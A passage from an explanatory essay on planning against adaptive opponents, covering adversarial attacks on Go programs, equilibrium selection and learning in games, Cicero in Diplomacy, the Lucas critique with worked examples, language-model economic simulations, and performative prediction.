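The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained less than 5 per cent as much as the nine-round defender, beat it in 81 per cent of games when it used 512 search steps, but in only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the defended programs didn't generalise from one kind of ring to the next, although people find the differences trivial. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength has little reason to explore such odd positions.

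*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network mixing the old and new types cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. That figure comes from 24 games supplied by Wang's team. Earlier defences had also worked against old attacks, but none of those that Wang's and Tseng's teams tested withstood an attacker trained against it.

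Adaptive opponents also expose weaknesses in agents for games other than Go. In an online card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found agents that were nearly even against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, though each agent had only one training run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied group of opponents makes an agent harder to exploit, but a purpose-trained attacker still beat every agent in that comparison more than half the time.

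So a program's record against its usual opponents is weak evidence of how it would do against someone who has studied it. Ataraxos's human opponent could probe for weaknesses over 20 games, but even that was a milder test than months of automated attack.

A much weaker rival might beat the delivery firm's planner, even a superhuman one, by finding one blind spot. But the Go attackers needed to practise on a copy of the program they were attacking, and their attack worked much less well on programs they hadn't practised on, winning 6 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against another. A rival can't practise on a copy of the firm's planner unless both rent the same AI system.

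### When interests are not exactly opposed

The minimax guarantee also fails when there are more than two players, because an equilibrium protects against one player changing strategy but not against two changing together. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three mix fifty-fifty, everyone averages zero, and no one can gain by changing alone. But if two of them secretly agree to match each other every round, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, whatever they do.

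A game between two players whose interests partly agree poses a problem because it may have several equilibria. Suppose the firm and its rival each choose one of two cities to enter, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows yearly profits in millions, with the firm's first.

| | Rival enters the larger city | Rival enters the smaller city |
|---|---|---|
| Firm enters the larger city | −2, −2 | 6, 3 |
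| Firm enters the smaller city | 3, 6 | −4, −4 |

In one equilibrium, the firm enters the larger city and the rival enters the smaller one, and in another they do the reverse. If each company plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both enter the larger city and lose 2 million. Both have a perfect model of the profits, but neither can calculate which equilibrium the other has in mind. This can't happen in matching pennies or any other two-player game with exactly opposed interests, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

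In a third equilibrium, each company picks the larger city with probability two thirds and earns 0.67 million on average. If the firm plays this strategy and the rival always picks the larger city, however, the firm loses 0.33 million on average. The firm can guarantee an average of 0.67 million, whatever the rival does, by picking the larger city with probability 7/15, but it would earn 3 million by conceding the larger city to a rival who wants it. The safe strategy is so cautious because it also guards against a rival willing to lose money to hurt the firm.

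Finding an equilibrium can also be hard in itself. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players can randomize their moves. Computer scientists compare finding it to searching a vast maze of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The task is to find the end of any path, given the start of one. An end must exist and each step is easy, but the path may be exponentially long. Problems that reduce to this search form the class PPAD. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, building on work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists.

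This is another worst-case result, though. Choosing among equilibria is the more persistent problem for a strategist, because a faster computer doesn't remove it.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has both difficulties. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. A player needs allies to make progress and usually has to betray one to win.

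In 2021, researchers at Meta used self-play, with no human games, to train an agent for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The agent was superhuman in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, it learned a strategy that worked badly with agents trained on human games, which the researchers took as evidence that the game has several equilibria. An agent can play one equilibrium perfectly and still do badly when the other players are following a different one.

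Meta's next program, Cicero (2022), therefore predicted the other players' moves with a model trained on human games. Its planner then looked for better moves that stayed close to how people play, and a language model wrote and read the messages. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

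Later work makes Cicero's negotiating look less impressive. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through better strategy, but it was weak at deception and persuasion. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) notes that Cicero needed a lot of human data and specialised design, and offers software that lets any language model play the full game. It also describes newer programs that rely on self-play or a little extra training.

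Cicero is good evidence that machines can do well in a game of shifting alliances, but it had the exact rules and learned how people play from tens of thousands of recorded games. The firm has only two cases of its rival facing a newcomer.

### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some games two rivals can't learn to predict each other's behavior, however intelligent they are and however often they meet.

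In their example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies once a day, and the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on which sides the coins show.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | Bob buys Ann an ice-cream cone | Ann buys Bob a coke |
| Ann shows tails | Ann buys Bob chips | Bob buys Ann a milk shake |

If the prize were a dollar, both players would know that the equilibrium is fifty-fifty, and each could predict the other's strategy, though not the other's next move. But when the prizes are treats, neither player knows how much the other likes each one, so neither can work out the other's equilibrium mix.

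Suppose first that Ann and Bob care only about today. Bob has mostly alternated for ten days, and Ann predicts he will show tails. Her best move is to show tails for certain. If Bob also predicts well, he expects this and shows heads, so Ann's prediction is wrong. Whenever both players are sure of their own move, one of them has a reason to switch. Both can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows roughly with what probability.

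But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both moves are exactly equally good. Say the first ten days lead Bob to predict that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. If $u$ is how much he values each outcome, he is indifferent between heads and tails only if

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

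Bob's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range of numbers before the game began. After ten days only finitely many histories are possible, so he could have reached only finitely many predictions. The chance that his tastes exactly satisfy any of these equations is therefore zero. The same is true for Ann and for every other day, so each day at least one of them is predicting badly.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may accept a loss today in order to learn or to mislead. Foster and Young's proof covers them by assuming that both players learn to predict each other. Each can always play fifty-fifty and lose almost nothing, and one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so neither can expect to gain much. If either player's move were predictable, the other could exploit it and gain a lot. So both must randomise for many days in a row, which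 again requires tastes that have zero probability.

The theorem covers any way of learning from the opponent's past moves. An early draft states that at least one player is badly wrong in almost every period, while the published abstract makes the weaker claim that this happens "a positive fraction of the time".

The result assumes that players are exactly rational. It doesn't apply to someone who tosses a coin whenever two options are within a cent of each other, and Foster and Young themselves showed in 2003 that nearly rational players can learn to predict each other most of the time. The result also assumes that players learn only from moves, whereas a firm can read its rival's accounts or hire its former managers. And behavior can look regular to an observer even when the players keep misjudging each other. In matching pennies, if each player chooses the best reply to the other's past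 frequencies of play, their average play approaches the equilibrium, so an economist watching them could forecast the share of heads quite well.

Bad predictions also do little damage in this game, because both players have a safe mix that loses them almost nothing. They would do much more damage in the game of the two cities, where a wrong guess puts both companies in the same place.

### A grain of truth

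Kalai and Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993 about players who start with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use and update by Bayes' rule. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero, the players are certain to learn to predict each other.

John Nachbar objected that this condition is very hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob care only about today, and each believes the other tosses a biased coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Their lists include every possible bias. But given these beliefs, one move almost always looks slightly better, so each player chooses that move with certainty, and the choice changes as evidence comes in. Neither is tossing a coin, so the true strategy was never on the other's list and, as with the van ban, Bayes' rule can't add it.

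The difficulty is circular because the rival's strategy depends on its model of the firm, so the firm's list has to include strategies based on reasoning about the firm and its list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a way around this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the same oracle, and answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. They used it to define a set of possible worlds large enough to include ones with other agents that reason in the same way.

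*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), an extended version of that work, says that the original did not state or prove its solution fully correctly. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be possible to tell that it has settled. The work shows that mutual prediction isn't contradictory in principle, but it doesn't give the firm a method it could run before the lease is due.

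### Learning without predicting

A player can also give up on prediction and aim to have few regrets. After $T$ rounds, a player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned in every round and what the player did earn:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the opponent's. A simple method gives each of $N$ actions a weight, raises the weights of those that would have done well, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player can see afterwards how every action would have done, the average regret is at most

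$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}},$$

whatever the opponent does. With ten actions, that comes to 34 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.034 a round. After ten rounds it is 3.4, or 0.34 a round, which is hardly a guarantee. In two-player games with exactly opposed interests, players who both learn this way approach the equilibrium on average, and poker programs use a relative of the method to compute their strategies.

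No-regret learning avoids Foster and Young's result because it doesn't require predicting the opponent's next move. Its weakness is that it measures regret against the moves the opponent actually made, as if the opponent would have made the same moves had the player acted differently.

Suppose the firm and its rival set prices every week. Each earns 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low ones. If only one charges low prices, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Whatever the rival charged in a given week, the firm would have earned 1 more with a low price than with a high one, so a no-regret learner ends up charging low prices almost every week. If the rival copies the firm's price from the week before, the firm earns about 1 a week and has no regret, even though steady high prices would have earned it 3.

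A stricter measure of regret counts how the rival would have responded to a different policy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in 2012 that no learning method can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. A rival might respond to the firm's first price with a price war that never ends, and the firm can't go back and try a different one.

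## The Lucas critique

A rival that answers one price with a permanent price war is an extreme case of a common problem. People's responses depend on what they expect a planner to do next, so a record of their behavior under one policy can mislead a planner considering another. Economists found this problem in national policy, where millions of people react to a government but hardly any are trying to defeat it. They call it the Lucas critique, after the American economist Robert Lucas.

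### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of national economies to advise governments. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the standard method as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government controls (tax rates, for instance), $\theta$ is a list of numbers estimated from past data, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. To compare policies, an economist tries different future values of $x$ while holding $\theta$ fixed, and sees which values give the best outcome. $F$ corresponds to the transition function in a Markov decision process, and everyone except the government is part of the environment.

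Lucas objected that $\theta$ is not a physical constant like the weight of a van. It summarises decisions, such as how much of a pay rise households spend or how many machines firms buy, and people make these decisions with a view of the future that includes what the government will do. He therefore treated a policy as a rule with settings $\lambda$, for example "raise interest rates by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation", and rewrote the model as

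$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a random disturbance to policy. A new $\lambda$ changes $x$ directly, and it also changes $\theta$. The standard method captures only the direct effect.

Lucas compared the true structure of the economy before a policy change with its true structure afterwards, so even unlimited data from the old policy would not be enough to determine what happens under a new one.

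The models of the time forecast well a few quarters ahead. Lucas argued that this success did not show they could predict the effects of policies, because the features behind it were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and rarely used data from before 1947. When an equation had erred in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its constant by the average error. These practices let a model track the parameters $\theta$ as they drift without explaining the drift. If $\theta$ drifts at random, next quarter's forecast can be accurate even though the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects has no limit.

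### Spending, investment and prices

Lucas worked through three parts of the standard models, starting with household spending. Suppose households spend 90 per cent of what they take to be their lasting income, which they estimate from past years because one good year may be luck. An equation fitted to their behavior will show spending rising slowly after income rises. If the government announces a permanent payment of 100 a year, households that believe the announcement spend 90 more at once. The fitted equation instead predicts that they spend about 39 more in the first year and gradually approach 90, if the latest year has a weight of 40 per cent in their estimate and they discount the future by 5 per cent a year.

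The investment example concerns a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The best forecasts of the day assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent, but governments often use such a credit as a temporary stimulus. Let $q$ be the chance that the government introduces the credit next year if it is off now, and $p$ the chance that it keeps the credit if it is on. With a cost of capital $r$ and a depreciation rate $d$, the investment gained by switching the credit on is proportional to

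$$1 + r + (q-p)(1-d).$$

Lucas used $r = 0.14$ and $d = 0.15$, and kept the size of the credit fixed while varying firms' beliefs about its future. If firms expect never to get the credit but believe it would be permanent once introduced ($q=0$, $p=1$), the expression equals 0.29. If they expect it to be off for five years on average and then on for one ($q=0.2$, $p=0$), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, because firms rush to buy before the credit ends. In the most extreme case it is nearly seven times as much. Lucas offered these as rough magnitudes and expected realistic delays to reduce them somewhat.

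The best-known example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many models treated it as a menu from which a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, a seller who sees the price of its own product rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. Only the former is a reason to produce more, so the seller compromises and attributes to its own market a share

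$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of any price rise it did not expect. Here $\tau^2$ measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, and $\sigma^2$ how much the general level varies around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share is a half. If an erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, it falls to a quarter, and the same surprise raises output half as much as before. Inflation that everyone expects doesn't raise output at all, yet data from years of steady average inflation would show what looks like a stable trade-off.

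### A perfect optimizer with old data

A small invented economy shows what this does to a planner. Let $\pi$ be inflation and $\pi^e$ expected inflation, both in per cent, and let unemployment be

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and everyone expects 2. A planner finds that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ fits the old data exactly, where $u$ is unemployment and $\pi$ is inflation, both in per cent. According to this equation, permanent inflation of 6 per cent would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. At first it does, but people come to expect 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

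Suppose the planner now has a precise goal, to minimise $u^2 + 0.25\pi^2$, and a perfect solver. Under the fitted equation, the best inflation rate is provably 6 per cent, which reduces the loss from 26 to 18. Once expectations catch up, the loss at that rate rises to 34, which is higher than at the start.

Re-planning, the usual remedy in robotics, makes the problem worse if the planner, like Lucas's forecasters, shifts the constant to fit the latest data before optimizing again.

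| Expected inflation | Fitted equation | Inflation chosen | Unemployment predicted | Unemployment in the end | Loss in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 - 0.5\pi$ | 6 | 3 | 5 | 34 |
| 6 | $8 - 0.5\pi$ | 8 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| 8 | $9 - 0.5\pi$ | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 | $10 - 0.5\pi$ | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The process settles at 10 per cent inflation. By then the planner's forecasts match the data exactly, so it has no reason to doubt its equation, which implies that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10 per cent. In fact, once people expected zero inflation, unemployment would be 5 per cent and the loss would fall from 50 to 25. A planner whose model included expectations could derive this in one line of algebra.

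### How large is the effect in practice?

The invented economy makes the effect as large as it can be, and the evidence from real data is less clear. Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected the articles that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them that the critique mattered empirically. This was puzzling, since central banks had changed their behavior. By one estimate, the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

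Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked whether changes of roughly this size would show up in the kind of data economists have. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so the critique applies by construction. Each run produced 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one, and people recognised the change at once. Rudebusch then fitted simple backward-looking equations, which predict output and inflation from past values alone, and applied a standard test for a break at the known date. Across three degrees of foresight, three pairs of historical rules and both equations, with 5,000 runs each, the test detected a break in 6 per cent of runs in the median case and 15.8 per cent at most. The test gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. The coefficients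 also moved little. The highest detection rate reached 45 per cent only when the economy responded about twice as strongly to interest rates.

This is good evidence that a model can ignore expectations and still work after a moderate change of policy. But the simulations leave out the effect that makes the planner fail in the invented economy, where only the constant changes and the slope stays at −0.5. Rudebusch's equations have no constants, and Rudebusch concedes in a footnote that a lower inflation target would shift one of the omitted constants, an "obvious Lucas critique effect". Rudebusch also warns that the equations may not suit policies outside historical experience.

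The test may also be at fault. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy and found that the most common test for the critique could not detect it in small samples. Rudebusch replied that economies like Lindé's reproduce real fluctuations poorly, and that tests for breaks do find them in other equations, including those for the Federal Reserve's behavior.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, then identified a weakness in the usual test. It assumes that random disturbances are equally large before and after the policy change, but a policy that controls inflation better also makes the economy calmer. In 20,000 simulations, allowing for this raised the detection rate from 9 to 45 per cent for the inflation equation and from 3 to 17 per cent for the output equation. In US data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found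 no break in either equation, while the corrected test found breaks in both, which Lubik and Surico date to the early 1980s. But the simulations assume that policy before 1979 was too weak to keep inflation anchored. With a milder policy change, the detection rate for the inflation equation rose only from 10 to 23 per cent. A break in the real data could also have causes other than policy.

Larger policy changes have clearer effects. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied about a century of British and American data and found sizeable shifts in the equations for wages. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down. But *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of earlier studies, reports that support for the critique disappears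 once one discounts studies with questionable models.

A successful policy can also hide the relation it depends on. Suppose a central bank sees each boom coming and raises interest rates just enough to stop inflation from rising. Inflation then stays at its target whatever happens to unemployment, and the data show no link between the two, even though the link is as strong as ever. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that McLeay and Tenreyro explained the apparent flattening of the Phillips curve this way in 2020. A planner who concluded from the flat curve that booms no longer cause inflation might stop raising rates during booms, even though those increases were keeping the curve flat.

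### Modelling goals instead of habits

Lucas's argument also suggests a remedy, which economists have pursued ever since. The modeller writes down what people want, what limits them and how they form expectations, then computes their best decisions under any policy, instead of recording what they do. The tastes and technology in such a model, which economists call "deep" parameters, should stay the same when policy changes, even though people's decisions change.

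The delivery firm could use the same approach. Suppose its records show that an occasional half-price week raises orders by 30 per cent. A solver that treats this increase as fixed might schedule a sale every fourth week, and customers would learn to hold their parcels until the next one. If the firm instead models what customers want, which is to send parcels cheaply without making urgent ones late, it can predict that they will wait for the sales.

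This works best when people understand the new policy. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a rule they had discussed and understood, but not to a series of unexplained decisions, because nobody knows how people will interpret those. Policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must therefore take them "into their confidence". The firm can follow this advice with its customers by announcing its sales, but it has good reasons not to explain its plans to its rival, and that secrecy makes the rival's response harder to predict.

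A parameter that economists call deep may still be unstable. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) compared a backward-looking model of the US economy with two forward-looking models of the kind economists had built in response to Lucas. They tested whether each model's equations for output and inflation changed after the third quarter of 1979, when Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve and changed its methods. If nothing had changed, differences as large as those observed would occur 35 per cent of the time for the backward-looking model, but only 0.15 per cent of the time for the better of the two forward-looking models. The backward-looking model also fitted the data better. When Estrella and Fuhrer instead estimated the date of the break from the data, all three models showed signs of instability. The result is evidence against those particular accounts of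 how people make decisions, but Estrella and Fuhrer say explicitly that they don't consider the whole approach misguided.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, raised a deeper objection about identification, which is whether data can distinguish between the possible values of a parameter at all. To separate supply from demand, economists used to assume, for example, that the weather in Brazil affects the supply of coffee but not American demand for it. But Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may stockpile coffee before the price rises. Once expectations matter, almost anything can affect almost any decision, so few of these assumptions remain believable.

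Sims also describes a firm that has to hire one period ahead and always expects the same demand. It always hires the same amount of labor, so its record doesn't show how it would respond if it expected demand to change. The delivery firm's data have the same defect. Its sales were a surprise, so customers had no reason to wait for one, and the data don't show how long they would wait. Sims grants that the large models are still useful, and proposes working with small statistical systems that impose much less theory.

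Control engineers know a version of the same problem, which *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) describes in their notation. Let $A$ be the share of a disturbance that would survive to the next period without intervention, $B$ the effect of the policy instrument and $F$ (here a number, not Lucas's function) the strength of the policy's response. An observer sees only the combined persistence, $A + BF$. With $F = 0.4$, an economy with $A = 0.9$ and $B = -0.5$ has a persistence of 0.7, and so does one with $A = 1.1$ and $B = -1$. Doubling $F$ reduces persistence to 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Both fit data from the old policy equally well, as the two models of the firm's rival did, so those data can't show which is right. But the paper argues that Lucas overstated the difficulty by treating it as impossible to solve in principle. If the planner can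 vary the instrument independently, it can estimate $A$ and $B$ separately.

Surprises in past policy sometimes provide such variation. McKay and Wolf showed in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, economists can work out the effect of a new rule by combining people's responses to past surprises. The main assumption is that people respond to the path of the interest rate, not to the rule that produces it. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls a closely related result "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". If people notice that the rule itself has changed, they may decide differently, in which case the old responses no longer apply.

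### Language models as the public

Some researchers now use language models to simulate how people respond to a policy. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated workers choose how many hours to work. Each has a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who dislikes taxes. Another language model sets tax rates for seven income brackets and revises them after the workers adjust. Standard formulas for the best tax rates assume that income responds to taxes in a fixed way, but in this simulation the response can change as the taxes do.

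The tax planner reached 90 per cent of the best achievable welfare when it changed the rates every 128 steps, but only 62 per cent when it changed them every eight. The workers needed about 120 steps to adapt, so with eight-step changes the planner was evaluating each policy before they had finished reacting to it.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on who sets the taxes, and suggest that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. That claim seems too strong. The workers respond to new policies, which is better than assuming fixed habits, but the researchers wrote the formula for what makes a worker better off, and workers learn from their prompts whether their last change of hours helped. The 90 per cent figure measures success inside the simulation. Voting doesn't show whether a language model given an entrepreneur's biography responds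 to a tax as an entrepreneur would.

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) describes how to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to act as the government in six established simulators of national economies. Each turn, the model reads the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed, then chooses an action such as a change in interest rates. The simulator advances one period and returns a reward for keeping inflation, output or unemployment near their targets. The paper describes the design and checks of the simulators but does not yet report results for trained models.

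One of those checks shows how much the choice of goal matters. When the researchers cut interest rates by hand in a simulated recession, the measured loss rose from 216 to 219 for a small cut and to 248 for one ten times as large. The loss covered too short a period for the benefits to appear, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to leave rates unchanged.

The design also raises the Lucas critique in a new form. It feeds the language model's actions into the simulator as shocks, meaning departures from the policy rule already built into the equations. The simulated public therefore appears to keep expecting the old rule, even if the language model departs from it systematically. Real people would eventually notice the pattern. Like the planner who chose 6 per cent inflation, the language model could learn a policy that works only if the public never notices.

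### Planning against people who reason

Lucas argued against treating people's past responses as fixed facts about the world. He still thought people who reason could be predicted, and called forecasting their responses to a well-understood rule "entirely operational", though scientifically more demanding. A planner avoids the mistake he described if it represents its opponents' goals and works out what they will do once they understand its policy. A government that announces a rule and keeps to it also avoids the circular problem of two rivals trying to guess each other's hidden strategies.

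Such a planner still needs the right goals, constraints and beliefs for the people it models. If the delivery firm assumes that its rival wants profit, but the rival's managers are paid for market share, the firm will predict the wrong reply even if it calculates the most profitable one perfectly. The firm may not find the error in its records, because both motives could have produced the same two price cuts. Predictors trained on past behavior have a similar limit. Cicero's opponents in the anonymous Diplomacy league had little reason to play differently from the people in its training games. If they had known that they were facing a program with recognisable habits, those games might have been a poorer guide to how they would play.

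The Lucas critique matters more when a plan is more unusual. The reassuring results for backward-looking models come from policy changes of the size that central banks have made before. A superhuman planner would be most useful when it found a policy nobody had tried, but past responses are least informative about those policies. The planner can reduce this risk with a trial. The firm could hold a sale every fourth week in one district and watch whether customers there begin to wait for it, but the trial has to last until they have noticed the pattern.

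## Predictions that change what they predict

Customers who wait for the delivery firm's next sale are responding to its pricing rule. People also respond to forecasts. If a navigation app tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a country road is the fastest way home, the road fills up and the forecast turns out wrong. Reflexivity is the general name for feedback in which beliefs or predictions about a social system change that system.

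Two related problems are easy to confuse with predictions that change what they predict. The Lucas critique concerns people who adapt to a new policy rule, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. Goodhart's law concerns measures that become unreliable once people have a reason to aim at them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The traffic forecast fails even though the drivers leaving the concert only want to get home and aren't trying to manipulate anything.

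### From Morgenstern to Soros

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so the outcome. He thought this set social events apart from natural ones.

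The American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in 1948 and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy. A false rumor that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Those who spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. A forecaster may therefore build a good record by influencing events rather than by understanding them.

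The investor George Soros applied the idea to financial markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), and added that the feedback can continue in both directions. Investors' beliefs move share prices, and prices change companies' real prospects. In the 1960s, conglomerates with expensive shares used them to buy other companies. These purchases raised the conglomerates' earnings per share, which seemed to justify the share price until the boom collapsed. Soros's theory explains how a boom can reinforce itself, but it doesn't give a way to calculate when the boom will end.

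### A published forecast that comes true

Two 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's on election forecasts, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else sees them. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it.

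Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast $x$ of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and the candidate then gets a share $R(x)$. Some voters may join the likely winner, and others may turn out to help the underdog. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 1, the result can't be higher. So $R(x) - x$ is at least zero at one end and at most zero at the other. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the difference must be exactly zero somewhere in between, and there

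$$R(x) = x.$$

If the pollster publishes that number, it comes true.

In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani trace the earlier pessimism to an infinite regress. If a forecaster corrects a forecast for people's reaction to it, people react to the corrected forecast too, and so on. The theorem shows that at least one forecast needs no further correction.

To find that forecast, though, the pollster has to know how voters would react to forecasts that nobody has published. $R$ is in effect the part of the model that describes other people, and the theorem assumes that $R$ exists but doesn't provide it. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but left open how to find one efficiently.

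The conditions can also fail. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can abruptly change a student's prospects. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a further limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

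### Chasing a moving target

Forecasters who don't know how people will react usually update their forecasts with the latest data. Suppose one announces each January how much warehouse rents in a city will change that year. Without any reaction, rents would rise by 10 per cent. With one, the change is

$$y = 10 + kx,$$

where $x$ is the forecast and both are in per cent. If tenants who expect higher rents hurry to sign leases, they push rents up further and $k$ is positive. If developers respond by building more warehouses, $k$ is negative. The first forecast is 10, and after that the forecaster publishes the previous year's outcome.

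| Year | Forecast, $k = 0.5$ | Outcome | Forecast, $k = -1.5$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | −5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 17.5 | −16.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | −16.25 | 34.4 |

A forecast comes true if $x = 10 + kx$, which gives $x = 10/(1-k)$. With $k = 0.5$, $x$ is 20, and the forecasts settle there because their distance from 20 halves every year. With $k = -1.5$, a forecast of 4 would come true, but the forecasts' distance from 4 grows by half every year. If rents can't rise by more than 30 per cent or fall by more than 20 per cent in a year, the forecasts end up alternating between those two limits.

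If $k$ were exactly 1, rents would always rise by 10 points more than the forecast, and no forecast could come true. The 1954 theorem rules this out by requiring a bounded outcome.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this analysis to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe people's reactions with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, retraining means choosing

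$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

the model that fits best the data produced under the last one. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

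Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

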